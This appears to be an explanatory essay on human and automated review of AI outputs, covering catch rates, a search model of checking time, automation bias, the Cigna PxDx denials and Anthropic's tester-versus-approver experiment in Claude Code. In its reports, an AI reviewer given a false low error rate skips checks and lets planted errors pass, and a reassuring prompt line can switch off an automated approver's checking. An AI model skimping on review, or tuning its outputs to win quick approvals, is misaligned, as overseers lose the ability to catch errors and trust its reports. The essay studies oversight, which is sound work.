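# Human review of AI outputs: when approval is substantive, and why drafting and approval are kept apart

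## What a review step is for, and when an approval is substantive

In human review of AI outputs, a person looks at what an AI system has produced and decides whether it takes effect. Hospitals use it for clinical summaries, banks for credit memos, and software firms for code. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, describes human review as a "load-bearing premise" of current AI rules. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires that a person be not only present but able to override the system.

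Review follows much the same sequence everywhere. A case comes in, such as a claim form or a scan. A series of automated steps, called the drafting chain, retrieves the relevant records, classifies and summarises the case, and produces an output, which may be a draft, a classification, a recommendation or a proposed action. A reviewer then approves, changes or rejects the output (changing and rejecting both count as overrides), and whatever the reviewer lets through takes effect. Where the AI system carries out actions by itself, review interrupts the process. In the design set out in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Some organisations give the reviewer's job to another AI model, called an automated approver.

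A hypothetical office issues 1,000 decision letters a day, all drafted by an AI system. Each letter tells someone whether a claim has succeeded and why. Of the drafts, 3% (30 a day) contain a material error, meaning a fault for which the task's owner would send the letter back, such as a wrong amount or a ground for refusal that the file does not support. Five reviewers approve the letters, and each has 420 working minutes a day. An escape is a material error in a letter that is sent out despite review. The catch rate is the share of faulty letters that the reviewers stop.

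### Three jobs for one signature

The office might want quite different things from these five people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they put a person into an automated decision, including slowing the process down and preserving jobs. It also notes that policymakers rarely specify which role they want. When the task is approving drafts, the three most important purposes are stopping errors, applying judgement that the system lacks, and making someone answerable.

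Crootof and colleagues describe a case from before today's language models that bears on how well review stops errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, in many cases without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for accusations that someone had supposedly checked.

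A reviewer's judgement matters when nothing in the draft is false. A system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. This is reasonable for most patients, but the estimate is useless for a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one, and a doctor who knows this will set it aside. Similarly, a draft at the letters office might correctly apply a deadline that a claimant missed while in hospital, even though the rules leave room for discretion.

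Answerability is much easier to supply, because it only requires a name on the record. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide. Over the following years it planned to spend almost $500 million fitting its destroyers with a reworked version of the system, as Crootof and colleagues recount. The captain answered for the collision, even though he had lacked the information he needed to prevent it. Elish calls a person who absorbs the responsibility without having meaningful control a "moral crumple zone", a term that *Flow-by-Flow* takes up.

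A signature at the letters office can work the same way. If a reviewer signs every letter unread, the office has a name for its files and an angry claimant has someone to complain about, but nobody has used any judgment and all the faulty letters still go out.

Even the answerability that an empty signature provides is arguably weak. People are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and understood the situation well enough. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. If office reviewers react similarly, an empty signature gives the employer someone to discipline but does little to make reviewers see the result as theirs and take care over it.

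### The counterfactual test

One test of whether an approval is substantive is whether the reviewer would have refused the output if it had been wrong. Suppose two reviewers approve the same letter, which happens to be correct. One compared the amount with the file and the other just clicked. Their records are identical, but the first would have refused a letter with the wrong amount, while the second would have approved it. The second approval is therefore box-ticking, even though the letter was fine.

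*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, contrasts ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively interrogates the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. This definition differs slightly from the counterfactual test because it concerns what the reviewer does, not whether the review could have changed anything. The two usually agree, but they give different results when a conscientious reviewer spends ten minutes comparing a letter with a case summary that came from the same drafting chain and contains the same wrong amount. The reviewer has made a real effort, but the comparison cannot reveal that error.

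As stated, a reviewer who refuses everything would pass the test, so it also needs to cover sound outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard way of modelling how people pick out a signal from noise, to separate two traits of someone who receives AI advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. An approval is informative only if the reviewer can discriminate.

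A little arithmetic shows why. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are faulty, $h$ the chance that the reviewer refuses a faulty draft (the catch rate), and $f$ the chance that the reviewer refuses a sound one. Among the drafts that the reviewer approves, the faulty share is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $h$ equals $f$, this reduces to $p$. So a reviewer who approves everything ($h = f = 0$) and one who refuses one draft in ten at random ($h = f = 0.1$) both leave the share of faulty drafts unchanged. If $p$ is 3%, a reviewer who refuses 80% of faulty drafts and 2% of sound ones reduces the faulty share of approved drafts to about 0.6%.

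Approval rates are a poor guide to whether a review is substantive. If 3% of drafts are faulty, a flawless reviewer approves 97% of drafts, and one who approves without checking approves 100%. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when most outputs go through unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be ceremonial. The problem is harder because accepting by default is a sensible habit when the drafter is usually right. A reviewer who never checks makes the correct decision 97 times in 100 but misses all the faulty drafts that the office hired a reviewer to catch.

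Nobody can observe whether a reviewer would have rejected a particular letter had it been faulty, but an organisation can estimate how often the reviewer rejects faulty letters by placing known faults in the queue (seeded errors) and counting the rejections. The rate will depend on the kind of fault. A reviewer may reliably catch wrong amounts but never notice an unsupported ground for refusal, in which case their approval is substantive only for the amounts.

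### What a refusal depends on

Suppose a draft letter grants 460 a month, but the file supports 640. The reviewer will refuse the draft only if all of these conditions hold. The reviewer must have time to open the file and must still be paying attention after however many correct letters came before. The file, or some other source, must establish the right figure (the ground truth). The reviewer must form a view of the amount that isn't simply taken from the draft, and must be able to send the letter back.

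Of the conditions for substantive approval, time is the one that a high volume of output reduces most directly. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that people can expand AI output easily while review capacity grows slowly, so review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. Reviewers need time to look things up. In an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a wrong figure escaped review 16 times, and in every case the reviewer had never looked up a line that exposed it.

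Attention and a source to check against are separate requirements, though both affect what the reviewer notices. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring fails at the first part when a file is buried in another system, and at the second when the reviewer is too tired to notice the information. Interpretation takes expertise, which is why the table of review conditions in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) requires that a reviewer be able to do the task unaided.

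A reviewer needs more than a reject button to have the power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill and willingness, and they ask separately whether an intervention is feasible given its effort and cost. A reviewer who has the formal power to refuse can lose it in practice when productivity targets reward quick acceptance.

The requirement that reviewers form their own view is the easiest to overlook, because reading the draft first feels like the natural way to review it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score before making a decision. They anchored on the score, and it did not make their decisions more accurate. A related problem is automation bias, where people accept an automated answer and overlook evidence against it. One remedy in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is to have reviewers record their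 judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) offers another breakdown, in which an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (roughly, sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The first three cover most of what is described above. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which is a fair addition because a reviewer with ample time and a complete file may still not care. The "if and only if" is a conceptual claim, not a measured result. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers have evaluated oversight mechanisms mostly under simulated conditions. It follows fairly directly from the test that each condition is necessary, but how much of each is enough depends on the task and on the errors that matter.

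### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The office doesn't need to have staff review each draft before it is sent. In a common taxonomy, which appears in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person can be in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance).

With approval beforehand, a reviewer decides on each letter, and a refusal stops a bad one from going out. With monitoring, letters go out by default while a supervisor watches the stream and can halt it, perhaps because refusals of claims have doubled since the morning. This takes much less work per letter, but it depends on a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one, and a letter with a wrong amount in it may look ordinary. With auditing, someone reads letters after they have gone out. This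 is too late to stop the errors in those letters, but the office may still be able to correct them and repair the drafting chain before tomorrow's thousand letters. The value of an audit depends on whether the harm is reversible. A second letter can fix many wrong amounts, but there is no similar fix for a deleted database with no backup.

The counterfactual test also applies to monitors and auditors. For a monitor, the test is whether they would have halted the stream if it had gone wrong, and for an auditor, it is whether the findings would have changed the process. These arrangements can also be combined, as in an example from Gaube and colleagues in which a radiologist corrects an individual AI report and also passes the pattern of errors on to people who can restrict or retrain the system.

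Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools) and found four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. So a fair amount of oversight happens before there is any output to approve. Some developers also took shortcuts that weaken the later review, such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly heavy users, so the interviews are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

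### Fictional oversight and the overseer who gets worse

Two position papers from the summer of 2026 describe how review goes wrong, and they locate the trouble in different places.

Kasneci and Kasneci attribute ineffective review to the organisation. They use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised but whose reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. They argue that people and AI systems adapt to each other under organisational pressure until review becomes confirmation. They recommend that organisations test a reviewer's actual power instead of treating the reviewer's presence as evidence of control. They also want to "separate suggestion from permission", which applies separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares an action may not also authorise it. Their diagnosis is useful, but they describe the article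 as a perspective piece that offers no prevalence estimate, so it does not show how many review steps the diagnosis fits.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that current agent design actively damages the capacities that oversight needs. The user both operates the agent and approves its actions, and stops paying close attention while trying to finish a task and answer one permission request after another. The record of what the agent did is long and dense, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, so the more the system does, the less prepared the user is to step in, a problem Bainbridge identified in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers treat quick approvals as success and tune the system accordingly, it may drift towards confident, easily skimmed outputs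 that get still quicker approvals.

They consider several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already running. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that users rarely engage with the details and that an explanation can itself anchor the user's judgement. A third is that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that training on human preferences relies on the assumption that approval tracks quality, which is the assumption in doubt.

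Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Research from several fields supports the claims about approval fatigue and overreliance. For lasting cognitive decline from AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports and early brain-recording evidence from essay writing, and they present the feedback loop as a possibility that nobody has yet measured. The argument also fits the letters office less well than some other settings, because reviewers there see one finished letter at a time instead of a long trail of actions, and they don't run the system for their own ends. But they could still lose the skill of deciding claims themselves, and the office could still tune its drafting chain on their approvals.

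The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If reviewers lack time or authority from the first day, the office can in principle provide what is missing. If reviewing itself wears reviewers down, a step that passes the counterfactual test at launch may fail it a year later, even with the same staff, files and rules, so the office would have to keep testing.

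## How long a real check takes

Five reviewers working 420 minutes each give the letters office 2,100 minutes a day. For 1,000 letters, that is 2.1 minutes per letter, including the time to open the file and find the right page. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly a careful reviewer finds a fault and how much damage a missed fault does.

*Counting the Bandages* reports that experts in GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of AI models on professional tasks, needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to review an output. At that ratio, 2.1 minutes of review would be enough only for a letter that takes under eight minutes to write from scratch. The comparison is rough because the 109 minutes is grading time, which may differ from the time needed to approve something.

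### Checking as a search

*Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, models checking with a formula that Koopman set out in the 1940s in work on search for the US Navy. If a letter contains a fault, the chance that a reviewer finds it within $V$ minutes is

$$h(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean time it takes to find a fault that is there. The formula describes someone who looks steadily but has no idea where the fault is. Each extra minute has the same chance of exposing a fault that is still hidden, so the early minutes find the most.

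In the preprint's worked example, $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, so reviewers who spend 2.1 minutes per letter catch 34% of faults, or about 10 of the day's 30. To catch 90%, they would need 11.5 minutes per letter, and the office would need about 27 reviewers. Catching 99% would take 23 minutes per letter and about 55 reviewers.

The 5 minutes is an assumed figure, used for illustration, and the results are sensitive to it. If reviewers needed only one minute on average to find a fault, they would catch 88% of faults in 2.1 minutes. An office that doesn't know its own $\kappa$ can't tell from review times alone whether its reviewers have enough time.

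### When another minute pays

It may not be worth catching 90% of faults. Suppose that a fault takes $R$ minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and costs $c$ minutes of someone's time if it escapes. With a share $p$ of letters faulty, the expected total per letter is

$$V + p\left[h(V)R + (1-h(V))c\right]$$

Another minute of checking adds one minute to the first term. It also gives the reviewer a chance of about $(p/\kappa)e^{-V/\kappa}$ of finding a fault, and each find saves $c-R$ minutes. At the very start of the check, when $V$ is zero, the expected saving per minute is $p(c-R)/\kappa$. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above the threshold

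$$p^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

The preprint's example sets $R$ at 10 minutes and $c$ at 600, meaning that an escape takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above it, the reviewer should keep going until another minute of checking saves only one minute elsewhere, which happens at

$$V^{*} = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{p}{p^{\dagger}}\right)$$

The office's error rate is 3%, so the best checking time is about 6.3 minutes per letter, which takes 15 reviewers. The table compares this with the alternatives. Its last column adds up checking, repairs and the cost of escapes, while the staffing column covers checking only.

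| Minutes per letter | Reviewers | Faulty letters caught per day | Escapes per day | Total minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 18,000 |
| 2.1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 6.3 | 15 | 22 | 8 | 11,600 |
| 11.5 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 13,600 |

At current staffing, another minute of checking saves about 2.3 minutes of trouble later. Even 27 reviewers, more than the model's recommended number, cost slightly less overall than five.

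These results depend heavily on $c$, the time lost to an escape. Five reviewers would be the right number if $c$ were about 264 minutes, but below about 177 minutes the office would do best not to check at all. The result therefore depends on whose time is counted. A wrongly refused claimant may spend days on an appeal, while the office spends perhaps half an hour on a corrected letter, and only if the claimant complains. If the office counts only its own half hour, the best choice under the formula is no review. The preprint counts the time lost to an escape whoever loses it, which seems right for a check meant to protect claimants, although minutes are a poor measure of harms such as a missed rent payment.

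### Better drafts and misplaced trust

If reviewers know the AI's error rate and spend the best checking time for it, the share of letters that go out faulty equals the 0.85% threshold, however far the AI's error rate is above it. The office would need about 29 reviewers if the AI got 10% of letters wrong and only two if it got 1% wrong, but about 8 faulty letters a day would go out in either case. A better AI therefore reduces the time spent checking but not the share of faulty letters sent, until its error rate falls below the threshold. Reviewers then stop checking, and further improvement means claimants receive fewer faulty letters.

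This result assumes that the office cuts its checking as the AI improves. If it kept five reviewers at 2.1 minutes per letter, halving the error rate would halve the number of errors that get past review. The result is best read as a warning against turning every gain in accuracy into a staffing cut.

Making faults easier to find reduces both the reviewers' work and the number of faulty letters that escape. If putting the relevant line of the file beside each figure in the letter halved $\kappa$ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%, about 4 faulty letters a day would escape instead of 8, and the office would need 12 reviewers instead of 15.

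The model also gives the loss from trusting the AI too much. If a reviewer believes the error rate is $m$ times lower than it is, but still checks a little, the expected loss per letter is $\kappa(m-1-\ln m)$ minutes. With $\kappa$ at 5 and tenfold over-trust, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per letter, but the extra missed faults turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. This example applies only if the actual error rate is above 8.5%. At the office's 3%, a reviewer who believes the rate is 0.3% stops checking. This saves 6.3 minutes of checking per letter but lets all 30 faults through, leaving everyone together 6.4 minutes per letter worse off.

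The preprint's conclusion that it is better to be wrong in the paranoid direction is only partly true for the letters office. A reviewer who trusts the AI half as much as they should wastes about 1.0 minute per letter, compared with 1.5 minutes for one who trusts it twice as much as they should, so modest caution wastes less time. But tenfold under-trust wastes 7.0 minutes, slightly more than the 6.4 from tenfold over-trust, because checking time can't fall below zero, which limits the loss from over-trust. The better argument for caution at this error rate is that claimants bear much of the harm from too little checking, while the office bears the burden of too much.

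Reviewers also can't determine the error rate by inspecting the model. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, the office would need to audit 352 letters and find no faults. Without such an audit, reviewers may base their trust on impressions. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators review outputs less critically as AI agents prove useful. This is informed testimony about a tendency, drawn from a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and it doesn't include a rate.

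An older experiment with management consultants shows the same pattern of faster and worse work. Its designers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. *Counting the Bandages* reports that consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time, while those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly but checked little because they had little to lose. The published data can't show which explanation is right.

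### How far to trust the model

The formulas assume that a letter has at most one fault that matters, that repairs introduce no new faults, and that reviewers raise no false alarms. They also assume that reviewers plan their time on each letter to minimise total minutes, including those other people lose to an escape, and then spend all of the planned time. They hold reviewers' $\kappa$ constant all day, ignoring any loss of attention over a session.

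Some of the results hold under other assumptions. The author tried two other search curves, and the exact formula for checking time failed with both, but in all 12 comparisons over-trust neither slowed the work nor reduced the errors that got through. If reviewers stop at the first fault they find, the escape rate is no longer constant but rises from 0.60% when the AI errs in 30% of drafts to 0.84% when it errs in 2%, so slightly more errors would get through with a better AI. The direction of the effects therefore deserves much more confidence than the staffing figures above.

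The author also tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures, and the author changed one figure in some briefs to make it wrong. The reviewer could look up the company filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

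The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookups found the most, as the search model predicts. But the model's exponential curve never reaches 100%, while a reviewer with nine lines to compare can check them all. Letters also contain a limited number of facts, so the model may underestimate how many errors long, systematic checks catch.

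When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually. In 96% of cases it looked up either none or all of the nine lines. As predicted, over-trust let errors through. When the reviewer was told that the error rate was 3% but it was really 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure escaped in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. A further 40 reviews included an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

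The experiment used one reviewer model and one kind of task, with the costs written into the instructions. It isn't direct evidence about people, who usually aren't told the costs and may check a few figures out of habit. It is more relevant to organisations that use an automated approver, because a reassuring line in the prompt about the drafter's record could be enough to stop the approver from checking.

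### What happened when output doubled

The office could also lose checking time without anyone deciding to cut it. If the drafting chain produced 2,000 letters a day and the same five people approved them, each letter would get just over a minute. In the search model, the catch rate would fall from 34% to 19%, and escapes would rise from about 20 a day to about 49.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By the end of the study, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The total number of pull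 requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median length of a change had also risen, from 35 lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by moving work away from human reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human review also became less substantive. The share of pull requests with a written review comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent approval stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

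A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely, and the records don't show how long anyone spent reading. But the number of changes each reviewer commented on stayed at three while the load doubled, and it would be an odd coincidence if the number worth commenting on had stayed the same too. Changes that did get comments also moved slowly, with the slowest tenth taking at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

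However, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by disproportionately more bug fixes. The lost review may have been catching little, or these measures may miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands. The researchers say they can't rule out such damage. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets and didn't assign AI use at random, so the shift may be larger or smaller at other firms.

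Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research and development code from 224 organisations on GitHub. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific contributors produce it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. They were therefore already getting less review than others before agentic coding tools came into use.

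### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most extreme figure for checking time comes from an American health insurance system much older than today's language models. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The same cases would have taken 10,500 hours at the letters office's pace.

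According to internal documents and former employees, Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims. A monthly scorecard showed the doctors how fast they were clearing such cases. If this account is right, spending more time on each case would hardly have helped, because a doctor who never opens the file can't discover that the list is wrong about a particular patient.

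The reporting also shows how an organisation can come to see checking as a waste of money. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the claims. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so an escape, in the search model's terms, costs the insurer very little on average, even if it costs the patient a good deal. One patient, himself a doctor, fought the denial of a $350 blood test until an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

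Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In court, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

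In one of those lawsuits, the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a related claim under California law, it added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

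At that stage a court must accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the judge didn't find that Cigna's doctors actually spent 1.2 seconds per case. He did find that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that the system hadn't processed their cases and they had offered no evidence in reply. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking depositions. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let the case proceed as a class action.

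## Why reviewers stop noticing errors

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check the work. A reviewer at the letters office could have ten minutes and an open file, intend to do the job well, and still approve a letter that grants 460 a month when the amount in the file is 640.

Four mechanisms can cause a reviewer to miss an error. The reviewer may trust the drafting chain and so look less closely, which is automation bias. Their attention may fade over a long session. Faults may be so rare that the reviewer has stopped expecting one. A figure in the draft may also have shaped the reviewer's idea of the right amount before they opened the file. Several mechanisms often operate at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, a break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't undo the influence of a figure they have already seen.

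### Trust, fatigue, rarity and anchoring

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, which discusses language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to process everything they already have. There have since been many examples in medicine. In one study the article describes, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs.

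*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the AI product didn't exist and the error rate was set high, the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice but don't measure the miss rate of a real clinic.

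Trusting an AI system often leads to better decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. Teaching reviewers to trust the system less will therefore reduce both the benefit and the harm. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

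Norman Mackworth gave the classic demonstration of declining vigilance in the 1940s, when he studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They noticed fewer of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Letters are more varied than a moving pointer, so the office's five reviewers may stay attentive for longer, but each of them reads 200 letters a day.

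Even a fresh reviewer is more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In visual search experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people looking for a target among distracting objects missed a much larger share of targets when few of the displays contained one. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that there isn't one. Each office reviewer meets about six faulty letters a day. If the drafting chain improved tenfold, they would meet about three in a five-day week, and on this evidence they would miss a larger share of them.

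Reviewers also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, research by Bastani and Cachon suggests that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI system as it becomes more reliable, because its failures are rare and unpredictable. Paying reviewers more would address this incentive problem but not the separate perceptual effect.

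Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who is alert and doesn't trust the draft. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration from the 1970s, a number from a rigged wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of a quantity it plainly had nothing to do with. A draft is a much more persuasive starting point. A reviewer who has just read "460 a month" goes to the file with that figure in mind, and may stop at an old payment of 460 without reaching the later page that raises it to 640. A colleague's draft could have the same effect.

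An organisation can partly tell these mechanisms apart by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers miss more errors later in the day, fatigue is a likely cause. If they miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common, rarity matters. If they still miss errors when they think a person wrote the draft, automation bias can't be the whole explanation. Most experiments on AI review don't vary these conditions separately, so their results usually fit more than one mechanism.

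### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The largest recent experiment on this comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. In its programming tool, Claude Code, an AI model writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the developer approves or rejects commands when a permission prompt appears. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated approver would take over this job by default on several subscription plans, and reported how the approver had compared with people.

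Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

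Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the approver had allowed.

| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The approver and the testers caught 137 of the same commands, and neither caught another 110. If a refusal from either is enough to stop a command, adding the person to the approver raises the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that the approver missed. They refused only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands that it blocked.

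These calculations assume that people would behave the same way if an approver screened prompts first, but they might not. A developer who sees three prompts a day instead of a hundred may read each one properly, or may assume that anything that got past the approver is safe. The experiment measured only people who were clicking through every prompt.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the decline, but so would experience, because after 50 harmless prompts a tester has good reason to expect another. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

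The low initial refusal rate is arguably more worrying than the decline. If every tester had stayed at 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous commands they approved.

The 13.6% catch rate may not match that of working developers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was destroyed, and a paid tester who wants to finish has some reason to press "approve". Developers protecting their own code might look harder. But people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, which would raise the testers' rate. Anthropic chose what to test and benefits if customers prefer its approver. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the approver refused harmless commands, and without that figure a catch rate is weak evidence of how well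 either can tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

Figures from real use suggest the same thing but are no more independent. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are presumably safe, so this alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated approver. However, users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do different work.

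Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the alternative to an automated approver was often no review. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

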